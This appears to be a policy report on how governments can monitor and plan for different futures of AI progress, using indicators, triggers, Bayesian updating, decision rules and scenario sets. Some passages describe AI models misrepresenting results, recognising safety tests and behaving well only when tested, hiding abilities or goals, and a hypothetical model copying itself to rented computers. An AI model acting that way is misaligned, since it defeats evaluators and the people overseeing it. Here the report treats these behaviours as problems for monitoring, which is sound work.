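In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that a gradual start proves little, because AI's effects may arrive slowly at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and that it is not obvious what they would do if machines took over mental work too. SIEPR adds that AI is spreading unusually fast and affects much of white-collar work at once instead of a single trade. The historical record is encouraging, because total employment grew through every earlier technological revolution, but it covers only a handful of cases, and none of those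 technologies could do tasks such as writing a legal brief.

These replies are strong if AI keeps improving but much weaker if it plateaus, which is the case CFG needs. A computer or a telephone network is a much better comparison for an AI that stays roughly as it is, makes mistakes and needs supervision than for one that can do anything a person can. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about slowing AI down includes the claim that AI frozen at today's level would still, over 20 years, transform society as much as the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept that, since the internet is one of their examples of a normal technology.

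"Today's level" has also changed since CFG published its claim about existing systems in July 2025. The systems of late 2026 can do much longer tasks, which makes Premise 1 easier to defend, although CFG said its argument did not need such progress.

### A future with little economic change

The Government Office for Science comes closer than CFG to describing a calm future. In its Slow Burn scenario, AI "causes less disruption than expected". The scenario scores 1 out of 5 for capability, adoption and labour displacement. The office suggests that AI's economic legacy could be modest, similar to that of information technology in the 1990s.

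Slow Burn is not disruptive at the scale of the whole labour market. Workers are displaced mainly from junior and routine roles in a few sectors, and sometimes employers just hire fewer people rather than cut jobs, much as the 2026 data suggest they are already doing. People who lose their jobs often accept much lower pay. Many office workers keep their jobs but spend the day supervising several AI agents.

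In Slow Burn, other domains change more. Hostile states send AI agents to argue with voters online before elections, and populist parties campaign against AI. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance. These are the office's assumptions, but they require no boom or breakthrough, only cheap systems that talk persuasively, which already exist. Planning for Slow Burn as business as usual could be reasonable for a finance ministry but not for an election commission.

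## How to monitor which future is arriving

Planners who prepare for several futures use indicators to notice which one is becoming more likely. Indicators are events or measurements that are more likely in some scenarios than in others. An indicator becomes a trigger when planners decide in advance that a certain event or value will make them reconsider a plan or act.

### What makes a good indicator

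A good indicator is an event or finding that is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Planners learn little about whether AI progress will accelerate or continue at its current pace when a technology company announces another large data centre, because such announcements are almost certain either way. They would learn much more if an outside audit found that AI had tripled the speed of a company's research, since few people would expect that without an acceleration.

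The signal also has to come early enough to act on. Public bodies in Europe take 12 to 24 months to buy something, according to *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook for decision-makers from the appliedAI Institute, a non-profit in Munich. An agency that checks its indicators every three months and then has to buy a new system may need 15 to 27 months' warning. Unemployment figures are reliable, but they arrive too late for anyone who has yet to set up a retraining programme. Sarma and colleagues would let governments respond to job losses as they appear, provided they have built the programmes beforehand. On security, they think governments should respond as soon as an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if no company sells the system yet.

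An indicator should be easy for outsiders to observe and hard for anyone to manipulate. Data centres do well on both counts because they are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model for the test. The most informative indicators tend to be the hardest for outsiders to observe. Only an AI company knows how fast its research is going, and it has reasons to exaggerate this to investors and play it down to regulators. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend combining many imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive signal.

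### From an uncertainty to a trigger

The Government Office for Science phrases its critical uncertainties as questions, such as whether AI will complement human labour or replace it. Planners cannot observe the answer directly, so they work out what they would see in each case. If AI were replacing workers, unemployment should rise faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. In the US, it has risen slightly more slowly in the most exposed occupations since 2022. Planners then choose a value for the indicator that other causes could not easily explain, set a time limit, and decide what they will do if the indicator reaches that value. The triggers below are illustrations.

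| Uncertainty | Indicator | Possible trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI speed up AI research? | How fast a company's models improve, as measured by outsiders | By June 2027, a second frontier company improves its models twice as fast as before | Redo every plan that assumes more than three years' warning |
| Will developers keep scaling? | The size of the largest training runs | Nobody starts a larger run for 18 months | Review spending that depends on better AI |
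| Will control become concentrated? | The time between a model's first use inside a company and its release | More than six months at two leading companies within a year | Negotiate early access for government evaluators |
| Will AI replace workers? | Unemployment in the most exposed occupations minus that in the least exposed | The difference grows by 1 percentage point within a year | Open the retraining programme |

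Each trigger needs a time limit. Without one, planners can always say that the event hasn't happened yet, and they learn nothing from the delay.

A lower threshold gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Setting two thresholds can ease the dilemma, with a low one for a minor step such as a review and a high one for a major step such as restricting releases.

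Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for planners who assume that AGI is far away to reconsider: AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers need more precise wording. In February 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings more. AI would reach that length around October 2026 if task length kept doubling every three months, but not until September 2027 at the older pace of seven months. Reaching it with an 80% success rate would take longer still. Two officials could therefore disagree by a year or more about when AI reaches the trigger.

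"Half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, the working hours or the code, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could pick whichever definition kept its figure below half. Even if AI did half of the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast. Sarma and colleagues also point out that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Planners should therefore track how fast the models improve as well as how much of the work AI does.

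The same researchers warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute their significance when they are reached. This warning partly conflicts with their own call for explicit triggers, but a trigger can require officials to hold a review, and to explain any decision to change nothing, without dictating the result.

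Thresholds can also change. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizons flawed but still the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to assume that this would require AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by five to eleven months at the two paces above, without any change in the measured trend. He may well be right, but a ministry that adjusts its triggers like this should record the old value and the reason for the change so that people can later judge how well the original trigger worked.

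If AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow. Sarma and colleagues want monitors to work more like quantitative traders, who follow many signals in real time. Monitors could track time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. Their list of indicators covers novel reasoning, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in compute, and capabilities that matter for national security. Most of these bear on a disagreement between forecasters. For instance, if companies spent far more on training runs but got little improvement, this would support the view that current methods are near their limits.

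AI companies have begun to publish some of the data needed for triggers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI report staff productivity. Anthropic also reports on its ability to oversee and interrupt AI agents, and OpenAI reports how fast it runs experiments and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a value at which it would limit the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests further measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents of subversion by AI. It argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, or whether people's ability to oversee it is keeping pace.

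### The appliedAI Institute's outlook

The appliedAI Institute publishes an outlook on AI progress with three projections for the 36 months from 2026 to 2029. The latest update, on 6 August 2026, gives a probability for each. One signal the institute monitors is SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI can fix real software problems.

| Projection | Probability | AI agents | SWE-bench score |
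|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | Unreliable outside narrow, well-defined tasks | not specified |
| Continued pace | 50% | Work for hours on tasks with several steps, within set limits | approaching 90% |
| Accelerated pace | 45% | Routinely manage work that lasts several days, and contribute substantially to AI research | above 95% |

Unlike the British scenarios, these projections do not overlap and are together meant to cover every possibility, so their probabilities can add up to 100%. The institute achieves this by separating them only by the speed of progress, which means the outlook can't help a planner who wants to know who will control AI. The institute leaves out regulation and the health of open-source AI because it thinks they affect how people use AI rather than how fast it improves.

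The appliedAI Institute follows 21 signals, grouped under four drivers of progress: new architectures and training methods, autonomous agents, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics. According to its full study of March 2026, the institute checks company announcements and security incidents daily, and benchmarks and research papers weekly, using AI tools for some of the scanning. It then asks whether a development affects one of the drivers, how large it is, and whether independent sources confirm it. The institute looks for trigger events every month, reviews the probabilities every quarter, and revises the whole document every year. After a trigger event, it aims to review the evidence within two weeks, and it publishes an explanation if a probability changes by more than 5 percentage points.

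People set the probabilities by judgement, not by formula. They weight the four drivers roughly equally, but think the automation of research is the most likely to determine whether progress continues or accelerates. The study also announces a panel of outside specialists, which did not yet exist in March.

Few forecasters explain their procedure this openly, and the openness makes its weaknesses easy to find. One trigger in the March study is that several AI companies report that AI writes most of their code, but according to the same study, leading firms were already reporting this. An event that has already happened can't serve as a warning and should count towards the 45% from the start. The website has a stricter version of the trigger, which covers research code.

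In March, the website's list of triggers also included a METR time horizon of more than 24 hours. The time horizon was 12 hours in February, so AI would have passed 24 hours in May at the recent pace or in September at the older, slower pace. The list no longer includes this trigger.

The probabilities in August were the same as in March, and many of the readings behind them still dated from early 2026. The website's forecast that AI will manage two-week tasks by 2029 assumes that task length doubles every seven months, but at that pace, February's 12 hours would reach two weeks in September 2027. The website also gives the 2026 investment of the big American cloud companies as over $600 billion in one place and over $350 billion in another. AI tools produce the readings and staff at the institute review them, but the reviewers evidently miss some errors.

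The boundary between the two likeliest projections is also vague. "Continued pace" means roughly the pace of recent years, but a doubling every seven months and one every three months could both fit that description. Over 36 months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about two and a half months of work at the slower pace and about 25 years of work at the faster one. In 2029, people could easily disagree about which projection had come true.

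### Turning a signal into a probability

Planners can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a signal should change their probabilities. The first trigger in the table of examples occurs if outside evaluators find by June 2027 that a second frontier company is improving its models twice as fast as before. Beforehand, a planner might put the chance of this, called the likelihood, at 0.1 in a plateau, 0.4 at continued pace and 0.8 under acceleration. If the trigger occurs, the planner multiplies each scenario's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides each result by the sum of all three.

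| Projection | Before | Likelihood | Product | After, if it happens | After, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1% | 10% |
| Continued pace | 50% | 0.4 | 0.200 | 35% | 69% |
| Accelerated pace | 45% | 0.8 | 0.360 | 64% | 21% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.565 | 100% | 100% |

The event makes acceleration the most likely projection but still leaves about a one-in-three chance of continued pace. This result depends heavily on the likelihoods, which are judgements. A sceptic might expect a one-time switch to AI coding tools to produce the same speed-up without a lasting acceleration, and so put the event's likelihood under continued pace at 0.7. The probability of acceleration would then rise only from 45% to 50%. Planners should write their likelihoods down before the event, because afterwards it is tempting to choose ones that support what they already believed.

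The last column shows how the planner should update if June 2027 passes without the event. The probability of acceleration falls from 45% to 21%. Planners who update only when something happens will miss this change. The appliedAI Institute's triggers make that mistake more likely, because they have no deadlines and because five of the eight point towards acceleration, two towards a plateau and none towards continued pace. The quarterly reviews could correct for it, but only if reviewers also ask what has not happened.

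A planner can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second signal with the same likelihoods arrives and the planner multiplies again, the probability of acceleration rises to 78%, and a third signal raises it to 88%. This is correct only if the signals are independent within each projection, meaning that someone who knew which projection was true could not use one signal to predict another. Signals of AI progress are rarely independent. For example, one new model can raise the best scores on several coding benchmarks in the same week. If the second signal only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 64%. If the two partly overlap, the first signal might raise the likelihoods of the second to 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, and the probability of acceleration would then be 66%.

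The institute lists SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, under both autonomous agents and the automation of research. It acknowledges that its four drivers influence one another, so anyone who treats them as independent arguments for acceleration will be overconfident.

The same mistake can make a plateau look too unlikely. The institute gives a plateau a 5% chance partly because progress would have to stall in all four drivers at once. If each driver had an independent 20% chance of stalling, the chance of all four stalling would be only 0.16%. But a collapse in investment could stall all four together, and if a collapse that did so had a 10% chance, a plateau would be at least that likely. The institute names outside shocks as the one plausible route to a plateau. The 5% is therefore mostly an estimate of how likely such a shock is, and benchmark scores are poor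 evidence for that.

### The nine questions in December 2026

The nine yes-or-no questions behind the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios can also serve as indicators, since most have explicit thresholds. The table gives the most defensible answers for December 2026.

| Factor | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Unclear | Agents were well below human level on two key benchmarks in early 2026 but have improved since |
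| Automated AI research | Probably not yet | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and the threshold is a threefold speed-up of research |
| Guardrails against misuse | Unknown | Only a catastrophe could settle the question |
| Scalable alignment | No | Models still cheat on work that people can check |
| Narrow US lead over China | Yes | Most estimates are between four and nine months |
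| Clear front-runner | No | Several American companies are within months of one another |
| Powerful open-weight models | Probably not | The best-known open models seem to be below 10^27 FLOP |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Unclear | The two countries compete openly, but the purpose of their state projects is hard to establish |
| Multilateral safety agreement | No | No binding agreement among the required countries restricts AI development |

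CFG's test for useful agents includes roughly human-level scores on benchmarks such as GAIA (multi-step research) and WebArena (tasks on websites). Agents did not meet that test in the appliedAI Institute's March study, which reports best AI scores of 75% on GAIA, compared with 92% for people, and 57% on WebArena, compared with about 85% for people. By July, the best system could still complete only about one in six freelance projects, but many of those are harder than the routine office tasks CFG has in mind.

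The question about guardrails is a poor indicator because evidence could show that they fail but not that they work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody knows whether those safeguards are sufficient. Several years without an incident could mean that they work, or that no capable attacker has tried to get around them.

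Alignment is easier to judge. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, models misrepresented results even when people could check them, so an alignment method that works when people can no longer check the results seems a long way off.

Whether an open-weight model has reached the threshold of 10^27 training FLOP depends on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so if Kimi K3 used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 60 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Models of this size usually use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so its training compute is probably far below the threshold. As with Kimi K2.5, this reflects where the threshold was set more than how capable the model is.

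The kind of agreement CFG describes would be public, because at least 20 countries would have to join it. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February. AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends a plan for the world to delay superintelligence until 2040, but it is not a sign that governments are negotiating such an agreement.

The rivalry is harder to score because CFG's definition depends on what governments intend. A government can spend $10 billion on AI for ordinary industrial reasons, and one that wanted a decisive advantage might well keep that aim quiet, as the US does in CFG's Arms Race story.

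In a weaker sense, the rivalry clearly came before automated research, because the US restricted China's access to AI chips years ago. CFG excluded an arms race without automated research because it doubted that governments would give AI such priority so early, and the chip controls count against that reasoning. If both countries have already crossed CFG's threshold, the world is now in a state that CFG excluded as implausible.

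Today's answers don't match any of CFG's 210 remaining combinations, because CFG also removed every future with neither automated research nor scalable alignment. CFG left these futures out because it considered them less relevant, not because it considered them unlikely, so the mismatch isn't a failed prediction. But planners can't identify the current scenario by looking up the present in CFG's set.

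If AI research became automated and nothing else changed, the world would again match a combination in the set, one of eight that differ only in their answers on agents, guardrails and rivalry. It would also meet the three conditions on which CFG based its scenario of conflict between the US and China: automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. These conditions would not make a conflict inevitable. But the last two already hold, so automated research is the factor to watch most closely.

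### What monitors cannot see

Benchmarks quickly stop being useful as indicators. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with around 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Once every good model passes a test, its scores are about equally likely in every scenario, so they no longer help to distinguish them. SWE-bench is also becoming less useful, since the appliedAI Institute's projections of continued and accelerated progress differ by only about five points near the top of the scale.

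Scores can also be misleading before a test is saturated. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking, and OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Evaluators can make scores more reliable by keeping their questions secret or replacing them every month, but that takes steady funding and independence from AI companies.

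Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, so that a pass is about five times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass provides almost no evidence of safety. A model that recognises a test could also hide its abilities. Monitors can't correct capability scores with a simple adjustment, because leaked questions raise scores and hidden abilities lower them.

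Outsiders usually test only the models that companies release. If AI's time horizon doubles every three months and a company keeps its best model to itself for six months, public measurements will be too low by a factor of four. If it doubles every month, the same delay would make them too low by a factor of 64. Outsiders would therefore be furthest behind during a take-off, when they most need current measurements.

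Compute is hard to track too. Outsiders can count data centres, but they can't see how a company divides its chips between training, research and customers. Their estimates of undisclosed training runs are still too rough to distinguish CFG's plateau path from its take-off path. Sarma and colleagues note that the best evidence on automated research, such as internal productivity data and records of who wrote which code, belongs to the companies. If only one company publishes such data, it may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention. The researchers suggest common reporting standards, which companies could adopt voluntarily or with government help, and perhaps a trusted consortium to share the data with regulators.

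Monitors have the fewest indicators for who controls AI. Sarma and colleagues' list has none, and the appliedAI Institute leaves the question out by design. Compute shares and the lags between competitors help in judging who can build advanced AI, but not who may use the best systems or who gives them orders. At present, no published indicator would change if a leading company let one person, for the first time, change a model's training without anyone else's approval. Governments could ask companies how many people have this power, how long they use a model internally before releasing it, and which customers get early access. This information would be fairly easy to collect.

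## How scenarios are used to choose policies

Governments have to make many decisions before any indicator shows which future is coming. A data centre takes two to four years to build, according to the appliedAI Institute, so a government that wants one in 2030 has to decide by 2028 at the latest. Before they know how fast AI will progress, officials can check how the decision would turn out in each scenario and change it while changes are still cheap.

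### Stress tests, backcasting and shocks

The Government Office for Science suggests six steps for reading each of its scenarios:

1. Ask how the team would meet its objectives in this future, and what would become easier or harder.
2. Plan how to tell whether the world is moving towards it, and what to measure.
3. Test the current plan to see where it fails, and note which changes would help in several scenarios.
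4. Consider which scenario is best for the country or the objective, and how the team's work could bring it about.
5. Discuss how other people, such as citizens or foreign officials, would see it.
6. Identify its good and bad aspects, and whether the proposal makes them more likely.

The third step is to stress-test the policy against each scenario. Suppose a ministry plans to replace a third of its caseworkers with AI by 2030. In Slow Burn, AI still needs people to step in now and then, so the ministry might have to rehire. In Augmented Growth, AI could do the work, but compute is scarce and hospitals might need it more. In Transformation Economy, the plan would save on salaries but add to mass unemployment. In Take-Off, it would hand more decisions to a system that hides its goals. The ministry could still go ahead with the plan but keep enough experienced staff to run the service by hand,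 which would help in all four scenarios.

Backcasting starts from a future the government wants and works back to the present. If hospitals in 2030 are to use only AI systems that independent experts have tested, those experts might have to start work in 2029. Parliament would then have to give them access to the systems in 2028, and recruitment would have to begin in 2027. This quickly shows whether there is still time. Backcasting is less useful when the desired future depends on others. Augmented Growth, for example, depends on allies agreeing on safety standards. The office therefore tells officials to separate what Britain controls from what it can only influence.

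Officials can also test a plan against sudden shocks. The office distinguishes policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expects. One of its examples is a welcome shock, worldwide support for safety standards. A government that has not planned for such support could easily miss the chance to use it.

### What the health department did

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios by taking high AI capability as given, because it saw the question for the health service as how to use and govern advanced AI, and who profits from it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions. Officials examined all three under the same headings, including patients' experience, the workforce and equity. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used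 the answers to refine the scenarios.

Using the same headings for each scenario makes them easy to compare. But the department discarded both scenarios in which progress slows, so it cannot test how a plan that relies on savings from AI would fare if AI proved less useful than expected. American developers also lead in all three remaining scenarios, and none scores above 3 for distribution. The department therefore cannot test its plans against a world in which hospitals depend on cheap open models and criminals use similar models to attack them. Its case study explains the method but does not name any policy that changed as a result.

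### Contingency plans

Contingency planners start with an event and work out what the government would have to do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask in advance who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut the computers down.

A plan for one event may not work for a slightly different one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore look for capabilities that help in many scenarios. In their small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. If that holds up, a government could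 start on both before it agrees on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment could do so in 32%, more than any other capability.

Some crises leave little room for missing capabilities. Of the 13 capabilities rated, 12 had no substitute in one or more of the loss-of-control scenarios. If each of the 12 independently had a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them would be ready is only 54%.

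### Exercises with human players

If a government proposes a treaty, companies and other governments will react. Role-play exercises let people try out those reactions, whereas the events in a written scenario don't change in response to a policy.

In the game Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the US, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

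*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies almost always raced one another when research was public, and governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity said it would not. Diplomats could use games like these to test a draft treaty and see from how players cheat which clauses need better verification.

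The games are poor evidence of how often real governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game and also wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came by word of mouth from groups interested in AI. Some patterns also follow from the rules. Governments spent most games catching up, which is to be expected because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early.

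### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision-making uses computers, which can test a plan against thousands of futures, where people in a workshop can examine only a handful. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as a way to improve decisions instead of predictions. Analysts start with a plan, calculate how it performs under many combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan and repeat the process.

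Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, in 200 cases. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose that far only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain reached underground reservoirs, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

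RAND then tested a version that kept the same early steps but had managers compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. This reduced the failures to about 30. Extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years cut them to 25, so nearly all of the improvement came from the commitment to check and adjust.

AI policy has no model comparable to those engineers use to calculate roughly how rainfall affects a water supply. Nobody can calculate how a licensing rule would affect the behaviour of AI companies, so Mengesha and colleagues had to use people's ratings instead.

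### Choosing with and without probabilities

Even without a model, a small table can show how the decision rule affects which policy a government chooses. Suppose a government faces the appliedAI Institute's three projections and can wait, build options (for example, by hiring experts and drafting emergency laws) or prepare fully now. The costs below, in billions of pounds, are invented and include damage as well as spending.

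| Policy | Plateau | Continued pace | Acceleration | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Build options | 10 | 15 | 45 | 25 | 28.25 |
| Prepare fully | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 20.75 |

A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future. Under acceleration, waiting costs 100 and the best policy, full preparation, costs 20, so the regret of waiting is 80. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest, which here is the policy of building options. The rule can be applied without assigning probabilities to the futures.

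A policy's expected cost is the average of its costs in each future, weighted by probability. With the institute's probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%, full preparation has an expected cost of 0.05 × 35 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.45 × 20 = 20.75, the lowest of the three policies.

The two rules lead to different policies because full preparation has a regret of 35 in the plateau scenario. Minimax regret counts the plateau as much as any other scenario, even though the institute thinks it has only a 5% chance. If the government left the plateau out as too unlikely, the largest regret of full preparation would be only 5, and full preparation would be best under both rules. Leaving out a scenario can therefore change which policy is chosen, even if nobody states a probability.

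Adding a policy that minimax regret would not select can also change which of the other policies it selects. Suppose a crash programme is added that costs 60 in a plateau, 50 at continued pace and 5 under acceleration. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule would not select it. But it lowers the best possible cost under acceleration from 20 to 5, which raises the regret of building options there from 25 to 40. The rule now selects full preparation instead of building options, although nothing about the original three policies has changed.

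People who disagree about probabilities may still be able to agree on a policy. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another. If the probability of a plateau stays at 5%, full preparation has a lower expected cost than building options whenever the probability of acceleration is above 20%, so officials who put it at 30% and 60% can both support full preparation. Even if acceleration is impossible, waiting has the lowest expected cost only when the probability of a plateau is above 71%.

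New evidence can still change which policy is best. If the trigger in the earlier example has not occurred by June 2027, the probability of acceleration falls to 21% and that of a plateau rises to 10%. Building options would then cost slightly less than full preparation. Minimax regret makes most sense when people can't agree whether a probability is above or below the level at which the best policy changes.

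### Measures for every future

The appliedAI Institute sorts 33 proposed measures for Europe by the projections in which they would be needed. It gives the combined probabilities of those projections as percentages.

| Needed in | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All three projections ("no regret") | 20 | Tracking AI capabilities, retraining workers, verifying people's identity online |
| Continued pace and acceleration (95%) | 8 | More computing capacity, defences against AI-powered cyberattacks |
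| Acceleration only (45%) | 5 | Plans for sudden mass unemployment, emergency sources of tax revenue |

These labels show where a measure would be useful, but not when to start it. Plans for mass unemployment are in the last group, but Sarma and colleagues point out that building retraining capacity and improving unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work.

A "no regret" measure can also have hidden costs. One of the 20 is to fund "moonshots" for new AI architectures, so that Europe depends less on foreign models. By the institute's definition, no new paradigm emerges in a plateau, so in that scenario the moonshots would have produced no breakthrough by 2029, though they might have trained useful researchers.

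Success could also be costly, because the institute considers new architectures the strongest driver of its acceleration projection. If the programme moved 5 percentage points of probability from continued pace to acceleration, the expected cost in the invented table would rise by £3 billion for a government that was waiting and £1.5 billion for one that was building options, but would not change for one that had prepared fully. The moonshots may still be worth funding, but Europe might regret them less if it has prepared for them to succeed.

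Mengesha and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires a no-regret capability to help without backfiring. But they rate each capability within a fixed scenario, so even this standard would not detect a measure that makes a worse scenario more likely.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

A RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sets out a common argument for early preparation. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid too soon for technical experts, monitoring and ways to test AI, but these would be useful anyway. In the invented table, too, waiting can cost more than preparing early, with a worst case of 100 compared with 35 for full preparation.

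The review also gives reasons not to rely on this argument. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers and keep people from using current AI for defence. Officials easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Anyone can also justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

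Mistakes in early rules can also be hard to correct. A law that covered only models above 10^26 FLOP, like the American rule in Big AI, would miss capable models such as Kimi K2.5. By the time legislators noticed, companies would have organised their work around the threshold, and some would lobby to keep it. In the table, full preparation is £7.5 billion cheaper on average than building options, so if mistakes added more than that to its cost in every future, building options would become the cheaper policy.

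The argument for acting early is stronger for expertise than for rules, because a government can reassign an expert more easily than it can repeal a law. Sarma and colleagues apply the argument mainly to expertise. They want security policy to assume the shorter plausible timelines, since building the means to evaluate AI before they are needed does much less harm than being surprised by a dangerous capability. Legislators who need early rules could give them an expiry date.

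### A policy whose value depends on who controls AI

The value of some policies depends on how widely control of AI is spread, as the British scenarios can show. Suppose Britain pays for a model close to the frontier and publishes its weights.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, open models are about 18 months behind those of the two dominant American companies. The British model would close most of that gap. Firms could change suppliers, more of the profits would stay in Britain, and the government would have something to bargain with. Criminals would benefit too, but security in this scenario is fairly good.

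In Open Frontier, open models have almost caught up with closed ones, so the British model would add hardly any competition. It would not add much danger either, because attackers already have similar models. But attackers are ahead of defenders in this scenario, so the government would do more good by spending the money on repairing vulnerable software. The policy is therefore a good investment when control is concentrated but a waste of money when control is widely shared. The two scenarios also differ in capability and security, but the policy's benefit depends mainly on the gap between open and closed models.

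A wide gap does not by itself justify publishing the weights. Control is also concentrated in the Take-Off scenario, but even unskilled attackers could do severe harm with the best systems, so a near-frontier open model could be disastrous.

Britain could pay for the model and wait until it was finished to decide whether to publish its weights. Before deciding, it could measure the gap at that time and test the model for dangerous abilities. If it kept the weights private at first, it could still publish them later. In the meantime, British firms could use the model through an interface, which would give them much of the benefit in the Transformation Economy scenario.

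## How earlier AI scenarios have held up

Critics can judge a set of scenarios by whether it included anything like the future that arrived, whether its authors identified the factors that mattered, and whether it led anyone to make better decisions. They can't mark a scenario right or wrong as they would a forecast, because its authors never claimed that it would happen.

If a set of scenarios has AI improving slowly in one, steadily in another and very fast in a third, one of them will roughly match whatever happens, so the set deserves credit only for getting more specific details right. Even specific details can be right by luck. If each of five scenarios had an independent 20% chance of getting some detail right, at least one would do so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Better decisions would be the most convincing evidence that scenarios are useful, but nobody knows what a ministry would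 have decided without them.

### Britain's first set

GO-Science wrote its first five scenarios in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They describe the year 2030, so it is too early to say which is closest, but the office's 2026 edition shows which parts it thought it had to change.

| Scenario of 2023 | The world in 2030 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, and investors are looking for the next big thing | Became Slow Burn, with adoption down from 2 to 1 and access up from 1 to 2 |
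| AI Wild West | Many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for misuse spread | Became Open Frontier, with capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' capable but narrow systems automate jobs, and the public turns against them | Became Transformation Economy, with adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A very general system spreads through the economy and may be impossible to evaluate fully | Became Take-Off, with safety down from 4 to 1 and global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
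| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | Merged into Take-Off, while the new Augmented Growth took its place in the set |

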